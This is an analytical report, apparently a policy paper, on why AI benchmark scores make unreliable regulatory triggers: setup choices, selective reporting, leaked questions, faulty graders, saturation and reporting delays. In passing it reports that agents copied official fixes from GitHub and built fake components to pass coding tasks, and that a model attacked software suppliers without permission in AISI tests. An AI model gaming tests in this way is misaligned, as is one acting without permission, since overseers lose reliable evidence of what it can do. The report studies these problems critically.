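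Differences in setup are more common and harder to judge, because both numbers can be correct. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the model two scores on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for keeping the model's earlier reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the standard scaffold, so the fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a large improvement, but a rule with a 90% threshold would have been triggered by only one of Astra's two scores.

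Outside scores are not always more reliable than developers' own. In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup understated Sol's performance by discarding its reasoning. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of result, clearly labelled.

Developers sometimes submit a different model from the one they release. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the Arena leaderboard that the operators described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). People who downloaded Llama 4 got another version. Meta denied inflating its scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the company had "fudged" them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*).

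Forlini mainly discusses the Astra launch, where several of these causes appeared within two days. She compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five sets of figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers with invented facts, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Sol's result on a hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI said it might restore the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. If an institution had set a threshold of 80% on FrontierMath, Fable 5.1's published score would have triggered a decision, dropped below the threshold a few hours later, and risen above it again the next day.

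OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said late changes were unsurprising because the model version and settings are often still changing just before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford pointed out that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. The edits also raised two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test, so they did not all favour OpenAI.

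One score change does look like selection. OpenAI gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists and 99.99% in the published post. ARC Prize had measured 98.6% at the highest reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one. OpenAI states in the post that it reports the maximum score at any effort, so the new figure is roughly what it would get by taking the best of six settings. The gain here was tiny, but on a noisier test the highest score from six equally good settings would be about 1.3 standard errors too high on average.

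### Choosing which benchmarks to report

A company can also leave out whole benchmarks, and rerunning the published ones will not reveal the omission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, encountered this when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) reproduced the developer's GPQA Diamond score. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own set it was about eight months behind.

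CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 show how much depends on the choice:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software, unpublished) | 44% | 60% |

DeepSeek's report did not include the last two. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from part of the test. Across all nine benchmarks, CAISI put Opus 4.6 about 200 points ahead of DeepSeek's model, which means its odds of solving a task were about three times as high.

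CAISI is a government body judging a foreign competitor, and its choice of benchmarks also affects its conclusion. However, it fixed the benchmarks before seeing any results and gave all the models the same scaffold and token limits. DeepSeek may not have hidden anything on purpose, since PortBench is not public and no developer could have reported a score on it. Still, if a government had decided to act once a freely downloadable model came within three months of the American frontier, DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks would have triggered action and CAISI's would not have.

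The same thing happened with another Chinese model two months later. Z.ai announced that its GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced the company's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test, but on PortBench the model scored well below even the older Opus 4.6.

Z.ai also published no results on hacking, security or safeguards. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's, and probably the highest of any downloadable model at its release. A trigger tied to developers' published hacking scores would not have fired for it. So selective publication can cause misses as well as false alarms. A rule can prevent such misses by naming the tests in advance and treating a missing score as if it had crossed the threshold.

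Selective reporting also affects American announcements. Astra's launch post reported record scores, but Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as Sol, according to TNW. An institution whose rule relied on that index would have seen no progress between the two models.

### Most scores come without a full description

A reader needs to know how the developer ran a test to tell whether error, setup or selection explains a difference between scores. In Evaluation Cards, a database from the EvalEval project that gathers published results for thousands of models, only about 3% of scores come with a complete description of their setup. For the rest, an outsider who gets a different score usually can't say why.

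The database also separates developers' own results from independent ones. For one leading model in its guide for policymakers, 31% of the results came from the developer. That share varies by subject, and in some categories the developer supplied every result. The guide advises policymakers not to rely on the numbers in those categories without seeking corroboration.

Reuel and Hardy noted that OpenAI's technical document for Astra omits even the number of questions in the company's internal hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't calculate the test's random error. At a rate of 4.2%, the standard error would be 1.4 points with 200 questions and 0.3 points with 5,000. The temporary drop from 4.2% to 2% could be noise with 200 questions, but almost certainly not with 5,000. Chen suggests that companies should say what changed in a test whenever they revise a published score,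 which would take very little effort.

### What independent reruns can fix

An independent rerun catches mistakes, replaces undisclosed settings with known ones, and shows whether the model on sale matches the model in the announcement. It also removes the advantage a developer gets from reporting its luckiest run. It corrects for a flattering choice of benchmarks only if the outside tester picks them, preferably before seeing any results and with some questions that no developer has seen.

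The tester's choices also affect scores. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token limits. For the mathematics tests, it used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower. Testers who don't talk to the developer may miss a setting like that, but accepting all the developer's advice may lead them to repeat its most favourable setup.

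Independent results also tend to come late. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the release. Arena listed Astra on its main text leaderboard eight days after launch because it first had to collect votes. ARC Prize had its results ready on launch day only because it had access to Astra beforehand.

Access can be limited even after a launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and a few days before the model was due to be available for download. The two institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on one benchmark with 41 tasks and is less certain than their estimates for other models.

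Closed models are also harder for outsiders to test. The two institutes tested versions of American models without the system-level safeguards that block dangerous requests, so that they could measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers don't get those versions, so a tester with a normal account may record a refusal even though the model is capable of the task. Before release, outsiders often have no access at all, so a rule that applies at that stage has to rely on the developer's own score or on testers the developer has approved.

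## Leaked questions, faulty grading and tasks unlike real work

An outside tester can reproduce a developer's benchmark score exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The answers may have been in the model's training data, the grading program may be faulty, or the tasks may not resemble the work the decision concerns.

### How test questions get into training data

Test material can reach a model without anyone cheating, because developers train models on enormous amounts of public text and code, and most benchmarks are public. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its 500 bug reports come from popular open-source programs. Each bug's fix is on the web, often with a discussion, the tests and the release notes. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), public test material can also enter a model's fine-tuning examples, the databases it searches, and the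 prompts that developers refine through repeated testing.

A little contamination can be enough to set off a trigger. If a model's true success rate is *p*, a share *c* of the questions has leaked, and the model gets a share *q* of the leaked ones right, then

score = (1 − *c*) × *p* + *c* × *q*.

Suppose a model's true score is 78%, a fifth of the questions have leaked, and the model gets 95% of those right. It will score 81.4% and set off a trigger at 80%. If true scores rise by three points a month, the trigger fires about three weeks early.

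### Looking for leaks

The most direct evidence of contamination is a model reproducing an answer that should not have been available to it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a search for such cases in models from three developers. OpenAI had begun to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the bug report did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that a parameter of that name had appeared around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the program.

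OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with 15 turns per task to vary its approach. GPT-5 could see the official fix, so a second AI model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly after seeing a snippet of the bug report. Claude quoted the changed lines of another fix word for word, including a programmer's comment. Gemini reproduced details of a bug report and its fix from the task's ID alone.

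These examples prove that models were exposed to the benchmark, but OpenAI did not publish how many it found or estimate how much they affected scores. If all 31 of GPT-5.2's surprising successes came from memory, they raised its score by 6.2 points.

Proving that a model has *not* seen the questions is much harder. A model that fails to recite a fix might recite it if prompted differently, and even a model that can't recite it may still have learned something from it. OpenAI compares this to students who see the exam answers in advance and do better even if they don't memorize them.

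The other main method is to compare results on benchmark questions with results on questions the model is less likely to have seen. In a study by Liang and colleagues, cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), models named the right file in a program up to 76% of the time for benchmark tasks and up to 53% for others. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) objects that this gap was reported without a margin of error and could have other causes. For example, SWE-bench Verified contains only bug reports that reviewers considered clear, and a clear report makes the file easier to find. The paper's own method compares benchmark tasks with similar tasks from the same programs, chosen without knowledge of the results. Its framework found broad susceptibility to leaks in SWE-bench Verified and a public leaderboard for agents, but fewer confirmed cases.

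Differences in difficulty also make scores hard to compare across benchmarks. When SWE-Bench Pro came out as a successor to SWE-Bench Verified, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored above 70% on Verified. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) attributes part of this gap to the newer tasks being longer and harder.

Random error can also hide a leak. If a model scores about 80% on 200 old questions and on 200 new ones, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 4 points. The difference must exceed 7.8 points to be significant, so a test of this size would usually miss the 3.4-point inflation in the example above. Even with 1,000 questions in each set, the test would miss it about half the time.

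Some detection methods measure how predictable the test's text is to a model, but they need probabilities that most companies don't reveal for their hosted models. *Cross-Context Verification* instead poses the same problem in several separate sessions, on the theory that a model will repeat a memorized solution unchanged. But an easy bug with one obvious fix will also produce the same answer every time.

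### Correct fixes that fail the tests

The automated tests in SWE-bench come from the change that originally fixed each bug. Programmers wrote them to confirm that their own fix worked, so the tests can reject other correct fixes.

OpenAI tried to screen out such tasks in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates and the company kept 500. For the February audit, it returned to the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one specific fix, and in 18.8% they covered features that were not in the description. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

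In one task, the tests rely on a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A programmer who solves the problem but picks another name fails. In another, the original change fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* works out that 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. If nobody could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be

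(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

A model must pass 450 tasks to score 90%. Even if it solved all 418 tasks not counted as flawed, it would also have to pass 32 flawed ones.

Models can sometimes exceed this ceiling by guessing the details that a strict test requires. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI models judge whether the tests for each of the 500 tasks were too strict, and flagged the 117 tasks where both agreed that they were. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The 30 best publicly submitted systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others.

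If guessing got a model through 31% of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed, it could score at most about 89%. A model that had memorized the original fixes could score higher. Solving the 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, plus all 418 tasks outside the flawed set, would give a score of 89.8%. A trigger at 90% might therefore fire for a model that had memorized enough answers, but never for one that was better at programming and hadn't seen them.

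Aggarwal and Hu also had an AI model loosen the strict tests, then regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed. 61% now passed, which would raise each of the 30 systems' scores by 7 to 12 points. Some of those passes are probably undeserved, because 29% of failed fixes also passed when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged.

Tests can also be too lenient. Aggarwal and Hu cite a project called SWE-ABS, in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing fixes from 30 leading systems, and all 30 changed rank.

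The average system in Aggarwal and Hu's study solved about 375 of the 500 tasks, or 75%. Stronger tests would lower that total by about 75, and loosening the tests that are too strict would raise it by 33 to 60, for a corrected score of 67% to 72%. This is a rough estimate, since the two projects may not have graded the same systems, but it suggests that two large grading errors can partly cancel out and leave a score only a few points off.

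### The successor has similar faults

OpenAI recommended in February that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted the advice in July after the review in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. In a separate check, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 broken, or 27.4%.

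The best score had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score means 587 solved tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks. The top model must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks, or at least 56 by the lower count of broken tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, found that the most common fault was tests so lenient that incomplete solutions passed. One task was to let users register on a website without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one.

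Models also looked up the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that copied official fixes from GitHub, which hosts the programs, on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks again. The other 114 account for 15.6 points of its original score, though a few may have failed the second time by chance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied existing solutions.

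Agents sometimes find other shortcuts, such as building a fake version of a software component they can't download. Dan and colleagues now block internet access during the test and grade each fix in a fresh copy of the program, which removes most of these fakes.

Estimates of how much of each benchmark is faulty vary a good deal, partly because the reviewers counted different things.

| Benchmark | Reviewers | Tasks covered | What they counted | Share |
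|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 hard tasks | Material flaws of any kind | 59% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 | Tests that are too strict | 23% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | All 731 public tasks | Broken tasks of any kind | 27–34% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 public tasks | Tests that are too strict | 35% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Dan and colleagues | All 731 public tasks | Tasks repaired or removed | 66% |

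The last figure overstates how many scores were wrong, because more than half of the repairs by Dan and colleagues mainly concerned the grading setup. Still, some repairs made a large difference. The tasks whose instructions they corrected included 18 that no system they tried had solved before. After the corrections, all the frontier systems solved 15 of them.

The best system now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. The result of a rule that names only "SWE-Bench Pro" would depend heavily on which version its writers meant. The new scores may also partly reflect memorization, since the official fixes were public before developers trained these models.

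### Wrong verdicts on computer tasks

Graders also make mistakes outside coding. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures by agents that operate websites and desktop programs, and concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of cases the agent had done the task, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. One broken task was to report the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery information. For an agent that scores 60%, correcting 15.3% of its failures would add about 6 points.

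Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they can't say how many successes were undeserved or whether the scores were too low overall. Their samples were also small, with between 23 and 57 runs from each of five benchmarks. They found no errors in the 24 runs from one benchmark, but the true error rate there could still be as high as 14%. Two AI models and two groups of people all judged the same 104 runs, and their estimates of the error rate ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

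Broken tasks make up a growing share of failures as models improve. If five tasks in a 100-task test are impossible to pass, they account for 10% of the failures of a weak model that fails 50 tasks, but 50% of the failures of a strong model that fails ten. This may be why OpenAI found so many flaws among the tasks that o3 struggled with, and why Epoch AI had earlier considered the error rate of SWE-bench Verified relatively low. Broken tasks therefore matter most for thresholds set near the top of a benchmark.

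### Real work is a different test

A benchmark with perfect grading can still fail to measure how well models do real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable averaged 82% on these tasks and Astra 65%. A firm using the index to choose between them would have had no reason to prefer Fable for such work.

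The models tended to settle for their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and miss the key findings in their results. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Most benchmarks give little information about these weaknesses. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmark designers often stick to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for the test. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) adds that one-off tests of text models don't capture how models interact with people and other systems.

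The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks. The first round of the study, in October, had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the second round had the same number, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a standard error of 7.5 points. The gap would then be a little over two standard errors, so it's probably real, but it could easily be 5 points or 30. The tasks also come from a single research organisation, so a bank or a hospital might see a different gap, or find that the other model scores higher.

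Two versions of the same index can also rank models differently. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on the overall index, but gives Astra 164 and Fable 167 on the software engineering version. Of these two models, only Astra would have set off a trigger at 165 on the overall index, and only Fable would have on the software engineering version.

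### Do popular benchmarks cover the risks that regulators name?

The mismatch between benchmarks and the decisions that depend on them may be even greater for public safety. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the dangerous abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice. They first checked the model against experts' labels on 597 questions.

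No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Only 31 were about hacking, and 17 were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Hallucination was by far the largest category, mostly because Prandi and colleagues included ordinary factual questions in it, reasoning that a wrong answer is a false statement presented as fact.

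The gap exists partly because Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, some of which are relevant to hacking and AI research. Specialised tests of dangerous abilities also exist, such as AISI's simulated cyberattacks. But the benchmarks the researchers chose include some of the best known, and scores on them give almost no evidence about a loss of human control.

This matters for the code's exemption for "similarly safe" models. If a company used general-knowledge tests to compare its new model with the old one, the two could match on every score even if the new model were far better at evading oversight.

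Researchers can check construct validity by changing the questions and seeing whether the score changes only when it should, but that check can also fail. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes a mistake in the study's own code that left one kind of change out of the questions on two benchmarks. The program graded the original questions twice, which would have made the models look perfectly stable. Someone who read only the final numbers couldn't have noticed the mistake. The study covers only two small models and five benchmarks, so it can't show how common such mistakes are.

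### Private and freshly written questions

The obvious remedy for contamination is to keep the questions secret. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks. For tests published online, it suggests password protection and "canary strings", distinctive text that helps developers find the test and remove it from their training data.

But outsiders can't check unpublished questions. FrontierMath, whose development OpenAI supports, consists of several hundred unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. In June, the new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

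If a third of the original problems rejected every correct answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. A government that planned to act when a model scored 80% could not have discovered this from the published scores. By contrast, anyone can read the tests in SWE-bench, and outsiders found many of their faults.

Even a published benchmark may be impossible to check. In October, Epoch AI reported on its reviews of eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and had too little information to decide on the other four.

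Private test questions also become less secret with use, because a tester who runs them on a company's hosted model has to send them to the company's servers and trust it not to train on them.

New questions avoid this problem for any model whose training ended before the questions existed, and the operators can publish them after the test. Dan and colleagues mention two projects, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, that keep collecting new bug reports for this reason. But a fixed threshold means something different if the new batch is easier or harder than the last.

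An evaluator can estimate the change in difficulty by testing an older model, whose training ended before either batch appeared, on both. If the older model averages 60% on the first batch and 56% on the second over many runs, the second is about four points harder for that model. The gap may differ for other models, so testing several older ones would give a better estimate.

Operators of a private benchmark can let the public check some of its questions by publishing a random sample after each round, along with the official answers. If a fifth of the questions were faulty, a sample of 20 would contain at least one faulty question about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰). The operators couldn't reuse the published questions, so they would have to keep paying experts to write new ones.

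## Saturated tests and the delay between capability and score

Even a benchmark with secret questions and sound grading can stop being useful as models improve. The best models may get almost perfect scores on a test that nearly all models failed a year earlier. A fixed threshold is most informative while scores are between these extremes, and that period can be shorter than the time between two meetings of the committee responsible for acting on the scores.

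### The S-shaped curve

A logistic curve is the usual way to describe how a score depends on ability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *P* is the share of questions a model gets right, *θ* is its ability, *b* is the difficulty of the test and *k* sets how steep the curve is. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half the questions right. The curve is steep there and flat at both ends.

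The slope at any point is *kP*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25*k* at 50% correct but only 0.0475*k* at 95%. The same gain in ability therefore adds about a fifth as many points at 95%. The standard error of the score also shrinks near the top, which makes up for some of this. Dividing the standard error by the slope gives the error in the estimated ability:

error in *θ* ≈ 1 / (*k*√(*nP*(1 − *P*))).

| Share correct | Error in estimated ability (50% correct = 1) |
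|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.25 |
| 90% | 1.7 |
| 95% | 2.3 |
| 99% | 5.0 |

A test would need more than five times as many questions to measure ability as precisely when a model scores 95% as when it scores 50%. Very low scores are as uninformative as very high ones. At 100%, the formula gives no finite estimate, because any sufficiently able model would get the same score.

The table covers only random error. If a faulty grader shifts every score by two points, the error in estimated ability is 5.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%, because the score rises more slowly with ability at 95% and nothing offsets this. An institution that sets its threshold at 95% to be sure the ability is present has chosen one of the levels where the score measures ability least accurately.

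*The Benchmark Ceiling* applies the same reasoning to single questions. In its model, a question separates the best AI models most clearly when its difficulty matches their ability. As the models improve, only the hardest questions still separate them, and few experts can write those. The cost of replacing outdated questions therefore rises faster than ability does. The companies that make tests capture only part of the public benefit, so they invest too little.

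### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

Tier 4 of FrontierMath contains its hardest problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6%.

Turning the logistic curve around shows how fast that was:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *k*(*θ* − *b*).

The log-odds of the score rose from −2.94 at 5% to 3.71 at 97.6%, an increase of 6.65 in 14 months, or 0.475 a month. Going from 20% to 80% takes an increase of 2.77, so if ability grew steadily, that stretch took about 5.8 months (2.77 / 0.475).

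An annual review would have had roughly an even chance of falling within the months when the best score rose from 20% to 80%. Otherwise it would have found a score below 20% one year and above 80% the next. Near the middle of that range, the score rises by about 12 points a month. If an official reads a best score of 50% that is four months old, the current best score is already about 87%.

The published scores climbed less smoothly. The table combines OpenAI's figure for Astra with results from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

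| Model | Release | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 75% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

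The best score in March was 38%, whereas a steady logistic curve would have reached about 71% by then. Even so, the best score rose from 19% to 88% in less than seven months, so the estimate of six months to go from 20% to 80% is about right.

Epoch AI changed the test during this period. It gave models ten times as many tokens from November 2025. In June 2026 it corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed 7, according to its changelog. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private problems. If it failed all 19 faulty problems, it solved 18 of the 29 sound ones, or 62%, and much of the apparent jump in April came from the correction.

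The score also now depends on only 41 problems, each worth 2.4 points. The 95% interval around Astra's 40 out of 41 runs from about 87% to 99.6%, which covers seven months of progress at the average rate. Around a score of 50%, the interval would cover two and a half months. The estimated length of the passage depends on the endpoints too. It becomes 6.6 months if the true starting score was 10%, and 7.6 months if the true final score was 90%.

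Epoch AI already has a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, asks models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, a selection that Epoch AI calls highly subjective. Astra solved two of the 68, a score of 3%. Its scores are thus too high on the easier test and too low on this one to be informative to a government that wants to follow its successors.

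### From the laboratory to the meeting

An ability appears on a leaderboard only after a developer has built the model, released it, and let outsiders test it. An institution may then have to wait for its next meeting to act on the score. The dates are unusually well documented for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI issued a public warning before the release.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. The table measures time from that night. The meeting is an invented example for an institution that meets on the last day of each quarter.

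| Event | Date in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical hacking ability | 6 August | 0 |
| OpenAI releases Astra; ARC Prize publishes its results | 3 September | 28 |
| Artificial Analysis publishes its index results | 9 September | 34 |
| Arena adds Astra to its main text leaderboard | 11 September | 36 |
| AISI reports on simulated supply-chain attacks | 28 September | 53 |
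| The institution meets | 30 September | 55 |

Counting from OpenAI's measurement understates the delay, since Astra must have had the ability for at least a few days before then. OpenAI was also already using the model, and it paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. A rule meant to control how a company uses its own models would have needed to apply at that point, four weeks before any public leaderboard could list Astra.

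Outside testers added little delay in measuring general ability. ARC Prize published on launch day and Artificial Analysis within a week. But an institution that met during that week would have relied on the launch-day index score, which showed almost no gain over GPT-5.6 Sol. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra six points above Sol and level with the leader, Claude Fable 5.1.

Results on dangerous abilities took longer to appear. AISI's report on how often Astra attacked software suppliers without permission came out 25 days after the release, only two days before the hypothetical institution's meeting. On average, a quarterly meeting schedule adds about six weeks of waiting and an annual one adds six months. For many institutions, this wait is the longest delay and the easiest to shorten.

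Some evaluators take much longer to add a model. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compared with release dates, shows a delay of 15 days for Claude Opus 4.6, 36 for GPT-5.4 and 77 for Gemini 3 Pro. METR says a measurement takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people check whether the model cheated. METR also skips some models. After its update of 8 May 2026, it still had no figure for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April.

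The delay never ends if a developer never releases the model. METR, like Arena, publishes an estimate only after a model is public. Epoch AI's table of index scores includes more than a dozen models from April 2026, but not Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested that month, so a trigger based on the index could not have fired for that model.

### Simulated networks that fell within eight months

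AISI measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. Experts build each range as a chain of machines and weaknesses. AISI notes that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts, so success on one is weaker evidence that a model could break into a well-defended company's network.

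In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a cyber range. It completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to do so, and it succeeded equally often.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos then succeeded 6 times out of 10. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at the first range. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three successes would appear about a quarter of the time.

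By December 2026, AI models had also completed AISI's hardest range, about eight months after first completing a smaller one. An institution that reviewed AISI's results each March would have seen no completed ranges in 2026 and all three completed in 2027.

Some of the tests that the company Irregular uses to measure AI models' hacking abilities still leave room for higher scores. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 small, well-defined challenges at least once. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, it succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. The small challenges are of little further use for comparing the best models, while on FrontierCyber gains in capability still produce large gains in score.

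### Time horizons without enough long tasks

METR's time horizons avoid the fixed ceiling of a percentage, because their scale is human working time and has no maximum. METR fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures, with the length of the task in place of difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *β* sets the steepness of the curve, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than *h* to estimate it well. When a model completes nearly all the long tasks, the test has almost no tasks longer than that model's *h*.

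In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and none exceeded 30 hours. Tasks were already scarce when *How to game the METR plot* criticized people for drawing large conclusions about AI progress from 14 of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours.

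The intervals widened as models approached the longest tasks. METR (2026) put the usual error at a factor of about two in each direction. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

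*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's data, estimates that horizons double about every 4.3 months. At that rate, the interval from 5.3 to 66 hours covers 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress, while the older factor of two in each direction covered less than nine months. If the trigger were 24 hours, Opus 4.6 might already have passed it or might have been more than two doublings short.

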